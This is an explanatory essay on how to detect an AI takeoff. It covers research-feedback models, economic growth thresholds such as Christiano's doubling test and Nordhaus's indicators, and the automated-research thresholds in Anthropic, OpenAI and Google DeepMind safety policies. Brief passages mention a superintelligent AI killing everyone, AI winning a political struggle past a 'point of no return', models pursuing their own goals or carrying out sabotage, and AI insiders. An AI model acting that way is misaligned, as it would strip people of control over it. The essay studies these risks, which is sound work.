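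Modest changes in the inputs could account for the seemingly large gap between the two estimates. The table applies the economists' formula to different figures for the growth in research effort since February 2025. It also shows the results if algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests.

| Research effort, as a multiple of its level without AI | Loop strength if efficiency triples yearly | Loop strength if it grows tenfold yearly |
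|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Naam's range fits the top of the middle column. The bottom right cell is already past the threshold, but it combines the most optimistic figures for effort and efficiency.

The calculation also averages over all 16 points, so it understates the recent return if AI's help has been growing. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Drawing on that work, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold but is probably getting close.

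Other replies to Naam concern what AI will do next. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years. Patel says both have many checkable problems that reward persistence and connections between neighboring fields. If he is right, k could rise suddenly. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

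In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group review the reasons an acceleration might not last. They find none of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On present evidence, the feedback loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but the shortfall could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of ten.

### Experiments, chips and training time

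The model so far does not account for whether a growing number of AI researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives two conditions for an explosion. AI must improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and labor must substitute for computing power easily enough.

The second condition can decide the outcome. Suppose labor and computing power contribute equally at first, and a company gets a hundred times as much labor but no more chips. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, output only doubles, and no amount of extra labor would raise it further. The loop would then stall even if r had looked high in the historical data. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity, but according to Cunningham and colleagues,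 the results were inconclusive.

Whether software alone could produce an explosion depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow as models do. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Careful AI researchers could also stop failing experiments early and avoid running badly designed ones. But small experiments may not show what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

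Past progress may also have depended on scale because some new methods evidently help only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Historical estimates of r would therefore be too high for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

Holding hardware fixed is a simplification. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops in which AI speeds up research in other fields and the extra income pays for more research. These loops could push the whole system past the threshold even if software improvements alone would not, though building chip factories takes years.

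Some research also has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can proceed at once. Even a million AI researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish if its result determines which experiment to run next.

The longest wait is usually for training. Chan and colleagues say a run can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.2, the sixth doubling would take three months. To keep accelerating after that, companies would have to train models faster or more than double the software's efficiency with each new model. Forethought thinks they could do both. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power.

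In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) builds a model around this delay, which he calls the generation time, or the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, so S reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Real improvements arrive in steps. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than a month, at most 48 fit into those four years, and capability stays finite however much each one adds.

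Growth can accelerate greatly without reaching infinity in a finite time, as it would if an AI's capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through four phases: steady growth at human speed, an acceleration as AI takes over and the generation time falls, steady but much faster growth once the generation time can fall no further, and finally a leveling off. The second phase would look like a runaway loop to anyone living through it. Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period can never establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens later.

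### A one-off boost or a self-sustaining loop?

AI may be good at only some parts of AI R&D. In Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), agents easily find improvements in areas where they can test ideas cheaply, such as prompts and the software around a model. Pretraining is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long, expensive run. Once the agents have found the easy improvements, progress slows again.

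Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways such a spurt could end. The code that runs a model on its chips might already be 50% efficient, so AI could at most double its speed. Or two processes might each use half of the computing power. If AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%, and it would fall by only half even if that process needed none.

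A spurt and a self-sustaining loop can look almost identical at first. Suppose a capabilities index had been rising by 10 points a year. In one company, AI doubles the pace to a constant 20 points a year. In another, the pace starts at 16 points a year and grows by half every year.

| Time since the change | Points gained after a one-off boost | Points gained with a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
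| 6 months | 10 | 9 |
| 12 months | 20 | 20 |
| 18 months | 30 | 33 |
| 24 months | 40 | 49 |
| 36 months | 60 | 94 |

If individual models scatter around the trend by 3 points, as in the earlier example, the two companies would be hard to distinguish for most of two years. They move 6 points apart only after about 21 months, by which time the second company's pace is more than three times the old one. Even then, the observer could not be sure the acceleration would last, because it might come from AI taking over more tasks each year and end once AI had taken over all of them.

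This is a serious drawback, because the distinction determines which controls would work. If the acceleration depends on new chips and staff, limiting the supply of chips would stop it. If it sustains itself, such a limit might slow AI progress but would not keep it from accelerating, and rules based on the computing power used to train a model would soon be out of date. Smith doubts that the distinction is so important, since AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous mathematical problems in about three years without an explosion. But the distinction still matters to a government that wants to slow AI progress.

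Observers cannot answer the question from scores alone, so they would have to examine the research process itself. The signs below are based mainly on the measurements that Burtsev, Ord and Cunningham's group recommend.

| What to observe | After a one-off boost | In a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort per point on the index | Levels off or falls | Stays above the threshold, about 15% on current estimates |
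| Pace when staff and computing power stop growing | Falls back | Keeps rising |
| Where AI finds improvements | Mostly where tests are cheap | Also in pretraining and new model designs |
| Time to develop each new generation | Little change | Shorter, unless each generation brings a larger gain |
| AI's share of important technical advances | Stalls below 100% | Rises until people are no longer a bottleneck |

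No single row is decisive. For example, training could become faster because a company bought better chips. AI could also make many important advances in a field where ideas were running out even faster.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that separates AI's growing ability from the growing difficulty of research. A company could give equally skilled teams the same computing power and ask each to make a training method 10% more efficient. Suppose one team, using last year's model, takes eight weeks to improve last year's method. A second team, using the new model, takes five weeks to improve that same method. A third, also using the new model, takes nine weeks to improve the current method.

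The new model made research 1.6 times as fast, but the work became 1.8 times as hard. On a logarithmic scale, AI made up for about 80% of the added difficulty, so the loop strength was 0.8. If the third team had needed only seven weeks, the work would have become 1.4 times as hard, and AI would have more than made up for the added difficulty.

The company could repeat the experiment with each new model to see whether the result approaches 1. The research problems would have to be representative of all its work, since a test limited to inexpensive, easily checked tasks would make a temporary burst of progress look like a lasting feedback loop. The teams would also have to work without ideas from competitors, so the result would leave out the exchange of ideas between companies, which could push the industry past the threshold before the company crosses it alone.

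## Economic growth as the mark of takeoff

Governments publish data on economic output, while most of the evidence about self-sustaining feedback is inside AI companies. In 2018, Paul Christiano used world output to define the oldest exact threshold in the takeoff debate. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, as Kokotajlo quotes him on the website of the research group AI Impacts.

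### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Output that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row roughly describes the present. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* uses about 3% a year as the ordinary growth rate of world output. Doubling output in four years would therefore require more than six times the usual growth rate throughout.

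Christiano designed the test to settle an argument about takeoff speed. He expected a gradual takeoff, in which weaker AI would raise growth far above normal before the most powerful AI arrived. On the view he opposed, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%. A four-year doubling would show that there had been a period of intermediate growth.

Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years or less. He found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. The oldest figures are very rough, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would apparently be the first in 5,000 years.

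Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on a small difference in how fast AI's output grows. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano himself, uses a simple model in which AI can replace people at any task, so world output is what people produce plus what AI produces. The table applies this model with human output growing by 3% a year. Year 5 is the first year in which world output doubles.

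| Year | World growth if AI output triples yearly | World growth if AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 24% | 13% |
| 4 | 53% | 37% |
| 5 | Just over 100% | Just over 100% |
| Total for years 1–4 | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Verdict | Slow | Fast |

The same reply raised the estimated odds of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly in borderline cases. It also acknowledged that different measures of output would probably give different results on whether a takeoff is fast, depending on how they value AI research relative to other intellectual work.

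### Why it makes a poor starting signal

Christiano's test compares two intervals without defining either as the start of takeoff. If we took the four-year doubling as the start, we would know about it only when the four years were over. In the left-hand column of the table, that happens about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. Statistical offices need months to publish their figures, so we might well learn of it after the one-year doubling had begun. In the right-hand column, the signal never comes in time. Davidson's model avoids this problem by defining the start by the tasks AI could do.

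Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the test would ever be settled. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it, he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, leaving no one to measure any later growth. He also thought that law and bureaucracy limit output more than technology does. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for approval. An AI that builds houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them.

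Christiano replied that AI would become useful gradually and would overtake people when it was improving about as fast as people could improve it. Its usefulness would then double in roughly a year, rather than weeks. By that point, he expected investment in AI research to be in the trillions of dollars, and AI revenues probably to be in the trillions too. He allowed for a hard takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

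### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo's essay against GDP as a metric accepts that growth may accelerate eventually, and attacks the assumption that this will happen at about the same time as the events that matter. His argument has five steps:

1. For anyone trying to prevent a disaster, the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.
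2. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and the faster growth, each after some delay.
3. The two may need different abilities. Winning a political struggle could turn out to be easier for AI than running a whole economy.
4. The delays may differ too. Faster growth needs new products, new factories and AI cheap enough to do ordinary jobs, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction.
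5. So the point of no return could come years before growth accelerates, or years after it, and anyone who expects the two together has to explain why.

The first step assumes that the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and an economist planning for unemployment could reasonably reject it. The rest is hard to dispute insofar as Kokotajlo claims only that the connection is loose. His further claim that the point of no return will probably come first needs more support. In one of his scenarios, which bears directly on takeoff, AI research speeds up so much that by the time one generation of tools has pushed growth above 3%, companies have already built several better generations, one of which may be dangerous.

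Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. One reader answered that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, enough to double it in 500 years. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and that his example was weaker than he had thought.

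He also argues that output figures can leave out large changes. He would rather judge a takeoff by whether small failures give warning of big ones, how many groups have advanced AI, how varied their systems are, how worried people are, and how strange the world has become. These conditions could change completely while growth stayed normal, for instance if governments kept their best AI off the market.

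Even large improvements in AI that everyone can buy may add little to economic output, because Amdahl's law applies to whole economies too. If AI makes half of what an economy produces ten times cheaper to make, and people want the two halves in fixed proportions, the same resources produce 1.8 times as much overall. At 10,000 times cheaper, they produce twice as much, so the further thousandfold improvement adds only about 10% to output. According to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), the economist Michael Spence likewise expects that the biggest economic transformation in history may hardly show in the statistics.

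### The case for waiting for real effects

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a much better one arrived. Faster product development would shorten the delay in Kokotajlo's fourth step, but it wouldn't address the case of AI that nobody sells.

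Many economists object instead that we can learn little from improvement in one input until we weight it by its value. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, points out that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014 without any explosion in economic growth. People still need food and other goods that computers can't supply, and production still needs labor, energy and materials. On this view, a benchmark score or a count of research tasks could also rise for decades without growth accelerating.

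In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline for advanced economies. Anthropic's chief executive has talked of 10–15%. If Moll and Imas are right, AI progress could accelerate for more than a decade without economic output coming close to doubling in four years. An observer who accepted only economic evidence would then miss a takeoff defined as faster AI progress, but would be right that it had not yet transformed the economy.

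### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for changes that should appear in the economy before growth explodes. In his model, people produce output with labor and "information capital", such as computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is below 1, labor eventually limits growth, however good computers become. If it is above 1, production relies more and more on information capital, which the economy can produce more of, so growth keeps accelerating. In his example, labor is fixed, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth then takes off after about 70 years.

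He set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year, which is close to doubling every four years. The table gives his results for the United States, from data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
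| Capital's share of income rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though computer equipment's share had slipped | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains, visible in industries that use IT | No broad acceleration | Negative |

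In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the recent trend, he found that the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. He put the corresponding date for information capital more than a century away, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

Those dates come from extending trends in a straight line, which is poorly suited to forecasting an acceleration. If capital's share started at 40% and its yearly rise grew by 5% each year, the share would reach 80% around 2050 instead. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, also objected that Nordhaus used fairly little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. His tests are better evidence that no economic takeoff had begun by 2015 than that none would begin this century.

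### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* has turned Nordhaus's one-time exercise into a monthly one. It launched in June 2026 with 12 indicators, including three of his tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. The Lab dropped the elasticity because nobody can estimate it promptly, and hidden productivity because no regular figures exist, though it plans to add some. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise, but the Lab was not sure it would, because each unit of capital may eventually produce more, which would make the ratio fall.

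| Indicator | Why a takeoff should raise it | Reading, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Scarce labor no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output not explained by labor or capital) | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
| Growth in output per hour worked | Machines replace labor | Neutral |
| Real 10-year interest rate | People who expect to be richer save less, and capital earns more | Neutral |
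| Capital's share of income | Machines replace labor | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, all the way down the supply chain | Machines build more of the machines | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Same | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Companies need more computing | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Software becomes more important | Mild |
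| Software and R&D as a share of private business capital | Same, for ideas in general | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | AI and new factories need power | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Same | Mild |

If the supply-chain measure reached 100%, no human labor would go into making electronics, from the mine to the finished product, so machines could reproduce themselves. The interest rate is the only indicator that depends directly on what people expect, so it could move before output does.

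To rate an indicator, the Lab fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the figures depart from it. It then simulates thousands of later values as if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level, and compares the latest year's average with the simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th counts as evidence against takeoff, and results between the 20th and 80th are neutral.

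By this rule, an indicator that had not changed since 2010 would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong reading. With 12 indicators, we should expect two or three such readings by chance, and the tracker had five. If the indicators were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 7%, but several measure overlapping parts of the same capital stock, so the true chance is higher.

The Lab notes that the two indicators with strong readings are continuing long upward trends, and Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising before modern AI existed. They count as strong because the Lab compares them with their 2010 levels instead of their trends. It chose this comparison because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence in itself. That makes sense for tracking a slow transformation, but it cannot show when one began. The growth and productivity figures, which should change most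 in a takeoff, were all neutral, and the Lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

### What a growth threshold is good for

An economic threshold is very hard to fake. A company can choose a benchmark on which its models score well or reword a staff survey, but to raise national output it would have to sell an enormous amount of goods and services, or deceive the statisticians who measure it. The figures are public, so outsiders can check them without access to an AI company. They are also closely related to things most people care about, such as incomes and jobs.

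The worst weakness of using growth is that it reveals a takeoff late. If an economy's growth normally averages 3%, varying by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and AI raises the average to 4.5%, it would take about four years of data for the new average to be two standard errors above the old one. Later revisions to the data could then change the estimated start date. New technologies can even reduce output at first, while companies pay to reorganize around them, as economists have argued about steam and electricity. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects productivity data to show no AI boom until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

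Growth can also rise without a takeoff. An economy that shrinks by 10% one year and fully recovers the next grows by about 11% in the second year. Data center construction counts toward output as it happens, even if the AI run there never speeds up research. A high threshold, such as growth of 19% a year for four years, would rule out most of these false alarms, but it would further delay recognition of a real takeoff.

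Some economists who study these figures do not want to wait for them before acting. A call to prepare for AI's economic effects was published in July 2026 with the signatures of more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Anton Korinek, one of its organizers, warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

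A growth threshold suits decisions that can wait until the economy changes, such as when to change taxes or unemployment benefits. It is a bad trigger for limits on AI training, since growth can still be normal when a takeoff is well underway. Growth data can also reveal a mistake in the earlier measures. If companies reported AI progress at ten times its previous pace for many years and economic growth never sped up, people would have good reason to question whether the companies' indexes measured anything useful.

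## Thresholds in company safety policies

Several AI companies have safety policies that set thresholds for automated AI research and describe what the company will do once it crosses them. These thresholds can give much earlier warning than growth figures, and the companies have evidence that outsiders lack. But each company defines its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them, even though it is also the one that would have to act. Anthropic provides the fullest record of this process because it rewrote its threshold several times, then announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

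### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments to add stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, gives an early wording of the threshold for AI research. A model crossed this threshold if it could do everything a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does, or if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling includes better algorithms as well as more chips, so a method that halves the computing power needed counts as much as doubling the hardware.

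AI could meet one half of that threshold years before the other. A model that does a junior researcher's job may hardly change the pace of progress if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two halves into separate levels, each with its own safeguards. If a model crossed the lower level, AI R&D-4, the company had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced those risks.

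By February 2026 the lower level had become hard to apply. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would have liked. The staff survey that METR criticized was part of that judgment. Anthropic dealt with the problem by applying the safeguard whether or not a model had crossed the threshold. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This approach works well when the safeguard is a report, but it would be much harder to justify for a safeguard that delays a model by months.

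Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the matter, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. Because it was unsure how high the risk was, it had a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act too.

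Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could accelerate progress enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic adopted the first meaning in version 3.1, calling the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

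The two readings still differ greatly. Anthropic's staff had reported a twofold gain in productivity with Opus 4.6 and about a fourfold gain in output in March. If those reports are accurate, the company had already crossed the threshold under the reading it rejected but was still some way short of it under the reading it chose.

### The wording in force since July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, provides two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to reach the point where they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second route has several conditions:

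1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
2. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
3. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
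4. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A footnote gives an example of the first condition. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, one year would bring two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would increase effective scale much less. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of research labor, as it does in the earlier model when a is 0.5, doubling the labor multiplies the pace by 1.41, and effective scale grows about 22-fold in a year.

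The second condition can raise the threshold substantially. Suppose a capabilities index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped with research, but by 14 points a year during the fastest run of three generations. The threshold is then 28 points a year. A company gaining 25 points a year would be improving at two and a half times its earlier average but still wouldn't meet the threshold.

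Anthropic's August risk report attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI. If that faster pace lasted for three generations, it could count as the baseline, and the pace would have to double again to reach the threshold. If it did not last, the baseline is the older, slower trend. Anthropic's policy gives no figure for the baseline, so outsiders can't tell which one applies.

The third condition doesn't require AI to double the pace by itself. A contribution of about 1.4 times, which is half of a doubling, could reasonably count as "substantially attributable". If AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, as METR estimates, that would comfortably satisfy the condition.

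The fourth condition requires a forecast of whether the feedback loop will strengthen, and the first also allows a forecast through the words "or expect". Forecasts help with early warning, since a model's scores reflect research done months before. But they also allow two people with the same data to disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed it

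In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it was using as of July 15. One of them, Model 2, appeared to be stronger than the company's best Mythos model, and Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been reached, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.

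METR read an unredacted version of the report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

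Estimates of the pace are far too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be decisive. The verdict for July therefore had to depend on the conditions without numbers, such as which baseline to use and what the trend would do next.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further. After reading her colleagues' October assessment alongside the policy, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz). Her conclusion is consistent with METR's view of July because she was judging evidence from about three months later. Published estimates had been climbing over those months. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report.

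Anthropic then changed its answer in the documents it had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares the successive versions, and the table shows them alongside the other judgments from 2026.

| Date | Source | Position on the threshold then in force |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 has not crossed the older, lower level, but this is hard to rule out |
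| August | Anthropic's risk report | Not met, with less confidence than before |
| October 26 | First securities filing | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| November 5 | METR | Plausibly crossed by July 15 |
| November | Cotra | Apparently crossed already |
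| November 9 | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Met |

The last two rows can both be true, because under the policy's second route a company can meet the threshold before any of its models does. The amendment bases its determination on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on anything the company had observed in current ones. The Mythos 5.2 document covers a single model.

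Anthropic was probably right to allow for this, because it admitted that it had missed an acceleration before. But doing so makes the determination very hard to check. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing, as Zinner points out. METR could examine and dispute the August figures, but nobody outside the company can do the same for the November forecast unless Anthropic shares it.

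### What Anthropic must do now

For this threshold, the policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do, and the measures it thinks the whole industry would need in order to keep the risk of catastrophe low.

| Area | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | Fund ambitious research into unconventional security methods | Show that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to succeed |
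| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or AI systems | Show that no insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe |
| Dangerous goals | Test models systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | Show that nobody has trained such goals into the models, on purpose or by accident |
| Misuse by customers | Find more ways around the safeguards in-house than paid outside testers find | Show that well-resourced groups are unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably |

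The company would report on its progress and have at least one outside expert review the reports. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the items in the right-hand column "unilaterally". Nothing in the middle column requires it to stop or slow training new models.

Anthropic had also finished or started some of the planned work before the November determination. It had launched the security research projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal for in-house testing as completed on October 6, after the company compared an automated system with outside testers' attempts to defeat its biological weapons safeguards. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Because of the earlier work, the immediate change was smaller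 than that news might suggest, and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged in its earlier policy to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 removed this pledge. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses the chance to do safety research on the best models.

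Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. Mowshowitz counters that people had relied on those promises when they made important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company with openly announcing that it would not keep them, but he expects the reversal to make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in a second post.

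In its argument, Anthropic explains why it would not want to pause alone, but not what the threshold is for, given that the company expects to do the work in the middle column regardless. Crossing the threshold mainly informs other people, who may or may not act on it.

Two provisions could still bind Anthropic. The first applies if the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second requires a full outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

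Both provisions depend on what "highly capable" means. The policy uses the term for a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But the November determination was based on a trend and on future models, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. On a narrow reading, the company could have met its threshold without having a highly capable model, and outside review would not be required. The words "about to develop" close this gap in the first provision but not in the second. Risk reports are due every three to six months, so the one after August's should appear by about mid-February 2027 and show which reading Anthropic has adopted.

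### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

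The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate "the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

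Applying all of the definitions to one imaginary company shows how much they matter. At this company, AI has tripled what researchers produce and is the main reason that its models improve twice as fast as before. The company expects the acceleration to continue, but AI can't yet replace any whole team.

| Threshold | What it measures | Has the company crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Uplift | Yes |
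| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of progress | Probably, but "substantially" has no number |
| Anthropic, doubled rate | Pace of progress, its cause and its likely future | On the line |
| Google DeepMind, automation | What AI can do | No |
| Anthropic, replacing all researchers | What AI can do | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | What AI can do, or a fivefold pace | No |

Of three companies in exactly this position, one could truthfully announce that it had crossed a threshold, another that it had not, and the third that it wasn't sure. A reader comparing the announcements would wrongly conclude that one company was ahead.

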